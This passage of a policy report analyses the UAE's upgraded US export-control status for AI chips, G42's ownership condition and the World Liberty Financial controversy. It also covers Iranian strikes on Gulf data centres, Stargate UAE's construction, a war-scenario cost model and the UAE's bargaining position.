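The main reason to doubt this forecast is that BIS chose to include the condition, which means someone in Washington wanted G42 to become American or wanted to be able to say that it would. If BIS extends the approval and gets nothing visible in return, it will show that the demand was not serious. A US holding company, a larger American minority stake or a joint venture would let both governments claim progress.

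American ownership of G42 would address only some of the criticisms of the upgrade. It would ease Chris McGuire's concern, reported by Il Foglio, that the UAE would become the first real competitor to the United States in computing. His other warning, about Chinese customers renting the chips, would still apply, because an American owner could also fail to spot a front company. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the UAE could keep a data centre secure. A buyer with Microsoft's engineers might reassure him more than a private-equity fund would.

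### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Any decision on G42 will also revive questions about the president's family. On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon's side agreed to pay about half a billion dollars for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched the cryptocurrency company with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy. The Senate Democrats cite reports that at least $187 million went up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs.

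Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, joined World Liberty's board after the investment, according to the Senate Democrats. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working at G42.

MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance then raised the total value of USD1, World Liberty's digital currency, from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. The issuer of such a currency can invest the dollars behind it and keep the interest. At a yield of 4 per cent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. The Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats quote.

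Their staff report lists ten policy actions since March 2025 that benefited the UAE and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The list includes CFIUS's clearance of the Cerebras investment, a $1.4 billion arms sale, a faster process for trusted foreign investors, the November 2025 chip approval and the pardon of Binance's founder. The report came out in June, so it does not cover the July upgrade.

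The list is uneven evidence that the money bought the policy. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for the whole world, and in November 2025 it gave the Saudi company Humain the same number of chips as G42. Both decisions are easy to explain without World Liberty. The July upgrade is harder to explain without it, since it favoured the UAE over its neighbours, but the war is another possible explanation. The Jerusalem Post, following the Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began. Their model was India, which won better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

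Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule "corrupt". She cited the president's financial disclosure and said he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake, according to ChinaTechNews. She wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify. In the House, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

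The White House denies any conflict of interest. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a House hearing in February that the accusation assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had. He said this was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. ChinaTechNews notes that the July rule contains no evidence that World Liberty influenced it, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

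Helberg's argument is a reasonable reply to the charge that the investment caused the exports, but it does little to address the conflict of interest. An official with such a conflict can make the same decision he would have made without one, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether he did. The text of the rule cannot show whether the investment influenced the decision either, because nobody would state such a motive in the Federal Register.

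The ownership plan makes this worse because Lutnick would decide whether a company chaired by the Trump family's business partner qualified as a U.S. company, under a test that BIS has not published. Any buyer of the shares would gain from a favourable decision, and the accusation would be much harder to dismiss if the buyer had ties to the president's circle. BIS could make the decision easier to defend by defining "U.S. company" before anyone signs a deal and publishing the terms of any renewal.

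### What Congress could do

Congress has no vote on whether BIS renews G42's approval in April, but it can make renewal politically uncomfortable. In July, Warren could request hearings but not call them, because the majority party runs the committees and controls their subpoenas. The Just Security article predicted that political scrutiny would grow if Congress changed hands in the November 2026 election. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, about three months before the deadline, so a hostile committee chair would have time to demand documents about the ownership talks and question Lutnick before he decides on renewal.

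A private-equity firm or other American buyer may not want its emails about Sheikh Tahnoon read out at a hearing. Hearings could therefore discourage the sale that would make G42 American, and push G42 and BIS towards an extension.

Changing the law is much harder than holding hearings. Congress could require licences for all advanced chips bound for the UAE, cap their number or write its own definition of a US company. The president could veto a separate bill, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Opponents of the upgrade would have a better chance if they attached a chip measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block because it authorises military programmes. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its present powers, became law in 2018 as part of a defence bill.

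A measure of that kind could affect G42 even if it never mentioned the UAE. A rule giving American customers priority for scarce chips would slow deliveries to Abu Dhabi, whatever BIS decided in April. Its effect on an American-owned G42 would depend on whether Congress defined American customers by ownership or by data centre location.

The larger risk to the UAE's status is a later change of president or political mood. BIS upgraded the country without public consultation and could downgrade it the same way. A Just Security article says the upgrade may be vulnerable if regional relationships shift or new leaders take over in Washington. It also questions whether the United States can keep favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia, though Washington could resolve that without hurting the UAE by upgrading the other two.

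India's experience is more encouraging for the UAE. The first Trump administration moved India into Country Group A:5 in 2018, and India stayed there through the Biden administration and was still there in 2026. But India's place never depended on one company's access to the most sought-after chips, and its government had not bought half of a business owned by a president's family. A future administration that wanted to reverse part of the upgrade could remove G42 from the approved list and leave the UAE in A:5. That would be quick and would damage the military partnership much less than removing the UAE from A:5.

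## The war with Iran and the cost of building data centres in the UAE

G42 gains little from licence-free access until it has data centres ready for the chips, and the war with Iran has made them slower and more expensive to build. Iranian drones disabled part of Amazon's cloud in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran named Stargate UAE as a possible target. G42 kept to its plan to open the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of the year. The other 800 megawatts will almost certainly open too late for the April 2027 deadline.

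### Attacks and threats since February

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Banking, transport and food-delivery apps went down, as did the website of the business news service EnterpriseAM.

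AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region had been damaged in several zones and was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy out. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in Just Security that AWS servers in both countries had been offline since early March, which is fair for Bahrain but seems too strong for the UAE.

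In April the IRGC threatened American technology companies operating in the region, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google. The same month Iran's armed forces released a video with an apparently accurate map of the Stargate UAE site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters did not report any strike on the site itself.

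The ceasefire with Iran broke down in July. President Trump declared it "over", and by 21 July American forces had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). The bombing therefore resumed within about two days of the July rule taking effect, so the renewed war has overlapped with almost all of G42's licence-free period so far.

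On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahrain's government said its air defences had intercepted the attack, and did not mention Amazon. AWS did not comment. AWS's status page had shown the word "Disrupted" since 1 March, so the word was not proof of a July hit, although some people on social media took it that way (International Business Times, *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*, 2026). The Just Security article presents the July hit as fact, but this evidence does not establish it.

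### Construction at Stargate UAE

In October 2025, before the war, G42 expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within about three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). UAE Preferred, a promotional website, gave an earlier target of the third quarter of 2026 for the first stage. If that was G42's own target, G42 missed it. The war did not change the year-end target. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) repeated it in June, as did a press release of 17 November, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026).

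Most of the evidence that work continued comes from people close to the project. G42 told Reuters in September that the campus was progressing as planned. In *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah cited unnamed people as saying that state-backed companies had kept building after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war.

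These statements could be checked against satellite images, but the latest one Epoch AI uses was taken three months before the war. It shows two partly finished buildings and no others clearly begun. Epoch AI's analysts compared the two with a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind but were going up faster, so Epoch AI projected that both sites would be running by December 2026. On 23 November it still counted no working capacity at Stargate UAE. Leber and his co-authors wrote in July that satellite imagery suggested the campus was moving forward despite the fighting, but they would have needed a more recent image than Epoch AI's to see this.

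In early December, the first 200 megawatts were due within weeks, but there was no independent confirmation that they were ready. Epoch AI's median estimate for completing the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic estimate is the third quarter of 2027, which assumes that work on eight more buildings started in parallel in December 2025. The median estimate was the same in the spring, but Epoch AI had no new image of the site to base an update on, so the unchanged date isn't evidence that the war caused no delay.

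Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the five-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials were considering building some of the centres underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, so that would mean the ranges of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling. The first gigawatt is to go ahead where it is, with some added protection against air attack.

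G42 did not confirm any of this, though it said the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect costs and dates.

### The data-centre cost model

Leber and his co-authors used a financial model to argue that the war had probably wiped out the UAE's advantage as a place to build data centres. Two of them had published the model a month earlier, with a third researcher, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in each of ten countries. In the model, a large cloud company owns the data centre, pays for it out of profits and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips.

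They add up twelve years of revenue, subtract the costs and taxes, and discount each year's result at about 6 per cent, because money earned later is worth less. They then add a value for the business at the end of the twelve years, equal to eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In the United States the total comes to roughly $10 billion. The war scenarios look like this:

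| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | Value in the UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The UAE's pre-war lead came mostly from speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to go from project approval to the first running chips in the UAE, and 24 in the United States. Just Security describes this as the time it "took" to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, but *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a cost comparison from the research institute GovAI, notes that nobody had yet built one of that size in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their 22-month figure rests largely on Epoch AI's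 projection for Stargate UAE, and they have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for countries other than the United States. They allow another year after the first chips are running to reach the full 100 megawatts.

Stargate UAE will therefore be the first test of the pre-war estimate of construction time. If it opens in December 2026, it will have taken about 19 months from its announcement, less than the estimate despite the war. If it opens six months later, it will have taken about 25 months, a month longer than the American figure.

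### Which wartime assumption matters most

The delay is the largest cost. A full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, but a six-month delay costs less than six times that because the owner still collects most of the revenue later and also buys the chips later. For an American site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the loss at $353 million for six months and $543 million for a year. The loss for a year is less than double the loss for six months partly because they discount by whole years, which makes the results change in jumps. The UAE's pre-war lead was worth about $350 million, so a six-month delay alone would roughly cancel it.

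The model includes staffing in running costs, but the war scenarios do not raise staffing costs, so they can reflect a shortage of workers only as delay. A shortage could be serious because the UAE depends on foreign engineers and construction managers, who can leave. According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, only around 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Some developers in the region have relaxed their rules on working in person, and employers may have to pay danger money.

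The second cost is insurance, because ordinary commercial policies often exclude war and the owner needs separate cover. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out at $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts. An annual premium of 0.5 per cent on that amount would be $19 million, or about $160 million before tax over twelve years, discounted at 6 per cent.

A premium of 0.5 per cent of capital spending may be far too low. One estimate put the price of war insurance in the Gulf after the fighting began at $5 million for every $100 million of cover, nineteen times the earlier price. If that is an annual rate, a 0.5 per cent premium would insure only a tenth of the data centre. Insuring all of it at 5 per cent would cost $190 million a year, or $1.6 billion over the twelve years, which is more than any plausible delay would cost. Rates should fall when the fighting stops, and nobody would commit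 to paying that much for twelve years. Abu Dhabi could also carry the risk itself, which would save the premium but leave it to bear the loss if a missile destroyed the chips.

Construction costs matter least, because chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost and their prices are much the same everywhere. The war mainly raises the price of the rest, such as building materials, which arrive through ports disrupted by Iranian attacks, including Jebel Ali and Fujairah. Iran and later the United States also blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which delayed hardware deliveries, according to the German broadcaster DW. If non-IT costs are 30 per cent of a $3.8 billion capital cost, a 10 per cent rise in them would add about $115 million.

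These rough figures add up to about $1.1 billion for the long war, which is very close to the drop in the published result. For the short war, their total is somewhat larger than the published drop. The delay accounts for at least half the loss in both cases. Without the delay, the insurance and construction costs of a short war would leave the UAE slightly ahead of the United States.

The Just Security article used the short-war case and called its assumptions relatively conservative. The ceasefire had just collapsed when the article appeared, so it should at least have mentioned the long-war case. But the first stage of Stargate UAE seems to have been delayed by less than six months, if G42's year-end date holds. The war has probably erased the UAE's small lead, but the model cannot show how far behind the country has fallen, partly because neither scenario includes the cost of hardening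 the buildings.

Hardening may still be good value, because concrete and interceptors add to the cheaper part of the budget and protect the expensive part. Spreading the campus across the country could cost more, because each new site needs its own power connection and delays in getting power reduce returns most.

### The case for building anyway

Cheap energy is the weakest argument for building in the Gulf, though people who still favour the region usually start with it. GovAI found that energy for a 100-megawatt data centre was cheaper in the United States, and that total costs in the two countries were similar. Electricity is also a small expense for an AI data centre, at under 5 per cent of revenue in the Carnegie model's American case. The UAE's real advantage has been supplying power quickly. It may lose that advantage as the campus grows, because the full site could use the equivalent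 of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

State money is a better argument for building in the UAE. The war has tightened Gulf budgets, but the Middle East Institute still counts capital among the fundamentals that it has not changed. Private developers are more cautious. About three months into the war, The Next Web reported that Pure Data Center Group had paused its investment decisions in the Middle East. The Carnegie model estimates what a profit-seeking cloud company would earn, but Abu Dhabi also wants an AI industry at home, so a return 1.7 per cent below the American one would matter little to it.

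Strong local demand could also offset the war's effect on a data centre's value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country, but they calculate that 5 per cent more revenue would raise its value by about 8.5 per cent, enough to cancel even the long-war penalty. Emirati ministries and banks that want their data kept in the country might well pay 5 per cent extra for local computing. Foreign customers have less reason to, particularly since AWS lost data in the UAE.

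The companies have mostly carried on. OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in the autumn, while regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Amazon, the company that Iran hit, has promised up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028 (The Washington Post, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). That is a modest commitment for a company spending $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

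G42 has hedged by building outside the UAE. In the first weeks of the war, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported that G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. Investors told Semafor they expected the UAE to stay active in AI but to look abroad for sites.

### What G42 can install before April

G42 can receive chips without a licence only until the April deadline, but it does not need to have them running by then. Developers normally take delivery of chips at the end of construction, however, when there is power to run them. If G42 follows that pattern, it can fill only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE before the deadline. That is a fifth of the cluster, or roughly 70,000 to 100,000 GB300 chips.

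Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to be running on 1 December 2026, about four months before the 6 April deadline. A six-month delay, as in the short-war scenario, would push the opening to June 2027. G42 would then have to accept chips before the buildings were finished or risk needing a licence for the chips.

The other 800 megawatts were unlikely to be ready by the April 2027 deadline even without the war. Work on the eight buildings began in December 2025, so if construction took a year and a half, they would have opened in mid-2027. The war has delayed them further, and each month of delay leaves more of the cluster dependent on BIS's decision in April.

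G42 could buy the chips early and store them. The rest of Stargate UAE needs about 280,000 chips, based on the current generation's power use, and they would cost about $8 billion at the price reported for the November 2025 approval. Tying up that money from April 2027 to January 2028 would cost about $360 million at the Carnegie model's annual rate of 6 per cent. The chips would also age in storage, and nine months is nearly a fifth of the model's four-year replacement cycle.

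Newer chips make stockpiling even less attractive. Epoch AI's forecast implies that the later buildings will hold about 75 per cent more computing power per megawatt than the first two, because better chips will be on sale by then. A data centre's power supply is fixed, so if G42 filled the later buildings with stockpiled chips, it would get much less computing from the same electricity. It would also have to persuade suppliers to sell it billions of dollars' worth of chips during a shortage, then store them within range of Iranian missiles.

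A limited stockpile of chips, perhaps enough for the next building or two, could still make sense in case the approval lapses. For later buildings, G42 would do better to focus on getting the approval renewed, or to let Oracle or OpenAI import the chips, since their approvals do not expire.

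## How far the UAE controls its AI buildout

The UAE controls the land, the electricity and much of the money behind its AI buildout, but the US government controls the supply of chips, and American companies are due to run the largest cluster. The April 2027 deadline gives Abu Dhabi a reason to give up more control in exchange for more chips, and the war makes it more reliant on American protection. Its bargaining position should improve once American companies have enough computing capacity in Abu Dhabi that losing it would hurt them, but that is unlikely to happen before the deadline.

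### Who may buy the chips

BIS decides who may buy through the approved list, but a lapse in April would not shut out the Emirati state. The Federal Register approval for government agencies has no expiry date, so a ministry could still import Nvidia servers for its own use on 7 April without a licence. But if the ministry hired G42 to run them, BIS might count G42 as an end user and require a licence. The government route could therefore work for military computing but would be of little use for a commercial cloud.

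The war helped the UAE obtain better terms in July, when BIS cited Emirati help against Iran, but it has not changed who may buy. Abu Dhabi can cite that help again in April.

### Who owns and runs them

G42 says it is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes. The operator of a data centre decides who gets an account, which software runs and what the logs record, so these two American companies will control the cluster's daily use even if G42 owns every chip. The owner collects the rent and decides what happens to the machines when the contract ends.

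If G42's approval lapsed, ownership would probably shift towards Americans too, because the easiest way to bring in new chips would be in Oracle's or OpenAI's name. The war may increase Emirati control over the most sensitive work. Officials are considering putting military data centres inside mountains, and they would be very unlikely to let a foreign company run those. The UAE could end up with full control of a few small, well-protected sites while Americans run the big ones.

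### Who rents the capacity

OpenAI's gigawatt is a fifth of the campus's planned capacity. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI about becoming tenants too but had signed none of them, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Google and Microsoft were the furthest along. All five are American, and the May 2025 framework reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, which leaves G42 with few possible tenants and in a weak position to set terms.

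Demand inside the UAE is growing. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, under a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements on the same visit, on matters from permits to the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The government wants agents in half of its sectors, services and operations by about April 2028. These customers could help fill G42's data centers, but they would rely on an American company's models.

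A lapse in April would barely affect OpenAI, which can import its own chips. It would matter more to customers who rent from G42, because G42 could not freely add capacity for them. The war mainly affects American tenants. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The list included Microsoft and two Stargate UAE partners, Oracle and Cisco.

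### Whose law reaches the data

Emirati law applies to every data centre in the country. The US Cloud Act also applies to data that American companies hold there. Data that a ministry stores in Microsoft's cloud in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to both countries' laws. American courts have less power over ministry data in a system that G42 runs alone.

That difference would largely disappear if G42 became American to keep its chips. The change would also complicate one of G42's business plans, the "digital embassy". Semafor describes it as a way for foreign governments to keep data in the UAE as a precaution against natural disasters and cybercrime, or because land and energy cost more at home. The name suggests that the data would stay under the client's law, as an embassy's files do. The client would have to trust the UAE to respect that, and also the US government if G42 were American.

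The war makes digital embassies harder to sell, since few governments will want the emergency copy of their data within range of Iranian missiles. It also exposes a weakness in keeping Emirati data at home. Most AWS customers recovered from the March strikes by restarting their systems elsewhere, and a ministry that wants the same protection must keep a copy of its data under another country's law.

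### Who can stop supply

BIS can block new chip exports by refusing licences after a lapse, and the UAE has no guaranteed national quota. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and its national caps, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

A chip embargo would take effect slowly, because the machines already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. If G42 had bought its chips evenly over the Carnegie model's four-year replacement cycle, a two-year embargo would leave half of them past their planned life.

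Cutting off the models would be much faster. OpenAI could disable its models for Emirati customers within hours, by its own choice or on a government order, and ADNOC's AI agents would stop working. The UAE could retaliate by cutting the power to OpenAI's machines, but it would then struggle to attract another foreign tenant. Iran can also disrupt ports and shipping, though that delays construction materials more than chips, which can come by air.

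### Who defends the sites

Emirati air defences protect the data centres, with help from American forces in the region. The April deadline does not affect this protection. The July rule also made it easier for the Emirati government to buy some military goods, and that permission has no expiry date.

Just Security mentions speculation that Gulf states committed to American AI partly to secure Washington's military support in a post-oil future, but argues that they are instead dealing with the fallout of an American-led war. 凤凰网 reports that Daniel Benaim, who handled the Arabian Peninsula in the Biden administration, compared the conflict to an economic earthquake for countries that had long presented themselves as safe havens.

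Abu Dhabi seems to be choosing its own defences. The plan to split up the campus is Emirati, although a US official was among Reuters' six sources for it, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that Washington at least knows about the plan.

### Where the aims conflict

Selling a majority of G42 to Americans would probably secure its access to chips, but Abu Dhabi would lose much of its say over the company. The sale could also make G42 a more attractive target for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who chose the companies they threatened because they were American.

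American tenants create a similar problem. As OpenAI or Microsoft puts more computing in Abu Dhabi, the US government has more reason to defend it and Iran has more reason to attack it. The tenants whose presence would protect the campus most therefore also have the most reason to stay away. So far the threat has changed the campus's layout more visibly than its list of tenants, since OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi after months of war. But OpenAI was already committed, so a better test is whether Google or Microsoft will take a large share of the other four gigawatts.

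### What the UAE can bargain with

The UAE's largest offer is its $1.4 trillion investment pledge, an average of $140 billion a year. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE implies that the chips and other computing equipment for the full five-gigawatt campus would cost roughly the same amount, so one average year of the pledge would cover the promised dollar-for-dollar match for the whole campus. The pledge gives Abu Dhabi leverage mainly while the money is unspent, because Abu Dhabi can slow future investments if BIS is difficult. Money already in American data centres is harder to withdraw, and American regulators have power over it.

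In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Jawaher Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, writes that the UAE is investing in Anthropic and xAI and that Core42 is tripling its data-centre capacity in the United States. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that Mubadala backs, has won $375 million from the Commerce Department for a quantum-computing foundry. Almheiri also points to the United States' $23.8 billion surplus in goods trade with the UAE in 2025, its fourth largest with any country.

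The UAE's stakes in AI companies probably bring it more goodwill than control. MGX helped fund OpenAI's Stargate Project, and the regional funds that Lee mentions may join OpenAI's next financing round. A company that needs so much outside money has good reason to speak up for its investors in Washington. But a minority investor cannot make an AI company build in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic is not on BIS's approved list for the UAE.

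Energy gives the UAE leverage because American companies are short of sites with available power. G42 plans to run the campus on nuclear, solar and gas. Abu Dhabi must supply its own homes and factories first, which also limits how much power it can offer.

Speed was a stronger argument for choosing Abu Dhabi a year ago. In January 2026 Peng Xiao said that more than 7,000 workers and over 100 cranes were on the site around the clock. He expected the first 200 megawatts within a couple of months, followed by another 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). At that pace the full campus would take two and a half to six more years. The first 200 megawatts were still unconfirmed in early December, about eight months after he had expected them. The war explains some of the delay, but a tenant choosing between Abu Dhabi and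 Texas will care more about the delay than its cause.

The UAE's military usefulness may have mattered more than its money and energy, which had not been enough to win licence-free access before the war. BIS also listed military usefulness first when it explained the July upgrade.

### What it can fall back on

G42's oldest hedge is to buy from several American chipmakers. According to Reddy, Peng Xiao said in January that G42's chips were "mostly Nvidia" but that it also had licences for Cerebras and AMD. This protects G42 against Nvidia shortages or high prices, but not against export restrictions imposed by BIS.

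Open models offer more independence because anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, and its developer cannot switch it off later. In July G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started, and Peng Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). An open model running in a G42 data centre would keep a ministry's agents working if OpenAI withdrew its model. It would still need chips, so it would not prevent the slower effects of a cut in chip supply.

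G42 and Analog, one of its portfolio companies, also signed memoranda of understanding in October with AMI Labs, AI researcher Yann LeCun's company, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026). LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, so the partnership gives G42 a small bet on another approach. Such memoranda usually don't commit the parties to spending money.

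Data centres abroad are the UAE's best hedge against the war. MGX's Paris project with Mistral gives Abu Dhabi a stake in European computing and a relationship with a model developer that Washington regulates less directly than OpenAI. But a data centre in France is subject to French law and will probably also need American chips. Core42's sites in the United States are out of Iran's range, but the US government has full jurisdiction over them.

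The UAE has largely given up China as an alternative to the US in advanced AI. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," one Emirati strategist told CSIS researchers in late 2024. A G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although a colleague admitted that much of it had already lost value. The break was less complete in telecoms, where the state-owned group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks, including data centres. Huawei could therefore still partner with Emirati telecoms companies, but bringing it back into G42's data centres would endanger the approval G42 is trying to keep.

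### Saudi Arabia without the upgrade

Saudi Arabia has obtained advanced chips without the UAE's status. The Saudi company Humain received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 in November 2025. It had at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by December, according to Just Security. The UAE did not confirm a first delivery under its own approval until May 2026. This suggests that Humain got its chips faster, although neither country has published the number delivered.

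The upgrade matters more for how many chips G42 can buy. Humain has talked of buying 600,000 chips over three years, and its November allowance covers less than 6 per cent of that. According to Semafor, the company aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. It will therefore have to go back to BIS for licences many times. Until 6 April, G42 can buy as many chips as it can pay for. If its approval then lapses, it will be in much the same position as Humain.

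American companies' approvals in the UAE do not expire, whatever happens to G42, whereas they still need licences to bring chips into a data centre in Riyadh. The UAE's status therefore makes it a more convenient place for American companies to build, but gives G42 only nine months of equal treatment. The Emirati government's approval is also permanent, and the Saudi government has no equivalent.

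Saudi Arabia has kept more freedom than the UAE in return for weaker access. It relies heavily on American technology, but it also has a deal with the Chinese company Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom. Humain's chief executive said in 2025 that its existing and unfinished data centres were sold out. That suggests Humain can find customers without the upgrade, though Just Security reports that its executives gave few specifics about their plans when questioned on a Saudi podcast in May 2026.

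In July the UAE became the first Arab country in Country Group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The Just Security article predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for similar terms. By early December there was no clear sign that any of them had obtained such terms. If Saudi Arabia received the same terms, American companies would have less reason to choose Abu Dhabi.

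### An exporter of intelligence, or a dependent one

In October 2026 Peng Xiao said that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). He meant that the country could use its electricity to run AI models and sell their output abroad over data cables. Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»* (2026) reports that he linked the plan to rising world demand and the UAE's advanced infrastructure. EconoTimes points out that this is his vision, not government policy. However, officials told CSIS that they wanted AI to supply 20 per cent of non-oil output by 2031.

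The whole campus would earn nearly $120 billion a year if it could fill all its capacity at the Carnegie model's initial rate of nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts. Peng Xiao argued in January that demand for running models already far exceeded supply, and that if America and its allies paused, their competitors would take the market.

His estimate that the campus could reach about four billion people refers to the population from Singapore to Milan, which he had earlier said Abu Dhabi could serve with little delay. Being close to these people gives the campus little advantage for chatbots. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Abu Dhabi to Singapore and back, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice a longer delay, so an American data centre could serve many of them too. G42 has named no overseas customers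 for the campus, and Peng Xiao conceded that it was hard to earn near-term returns in Africa, one of the markets he hopes to serve.

AI also differs from oil in that Abu Dhabi owns its oil but would have to keep buying the equipment that produces its "intelligence". Replacing $140 billion of computing equipment every four years would cost about $35 billion a year, much of it going to American suppliers. OpenAI and Oracle would also keep part of the revenue from the cluster they operate. The UAE could still make good money, as many countries do by importing machines and exporting what they produce, but the income would depend on Washington continuing to allow the imports.

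The best argument that each American permission makes the UAE more dependent is that the country will have more chips to replace and more services that would be disrupted if it lost access to OpenAI's models. The latest permission also came with a condition about who owns G42. The Just Security article emphasises the opposite danger, that the United States has given away control over computing power.

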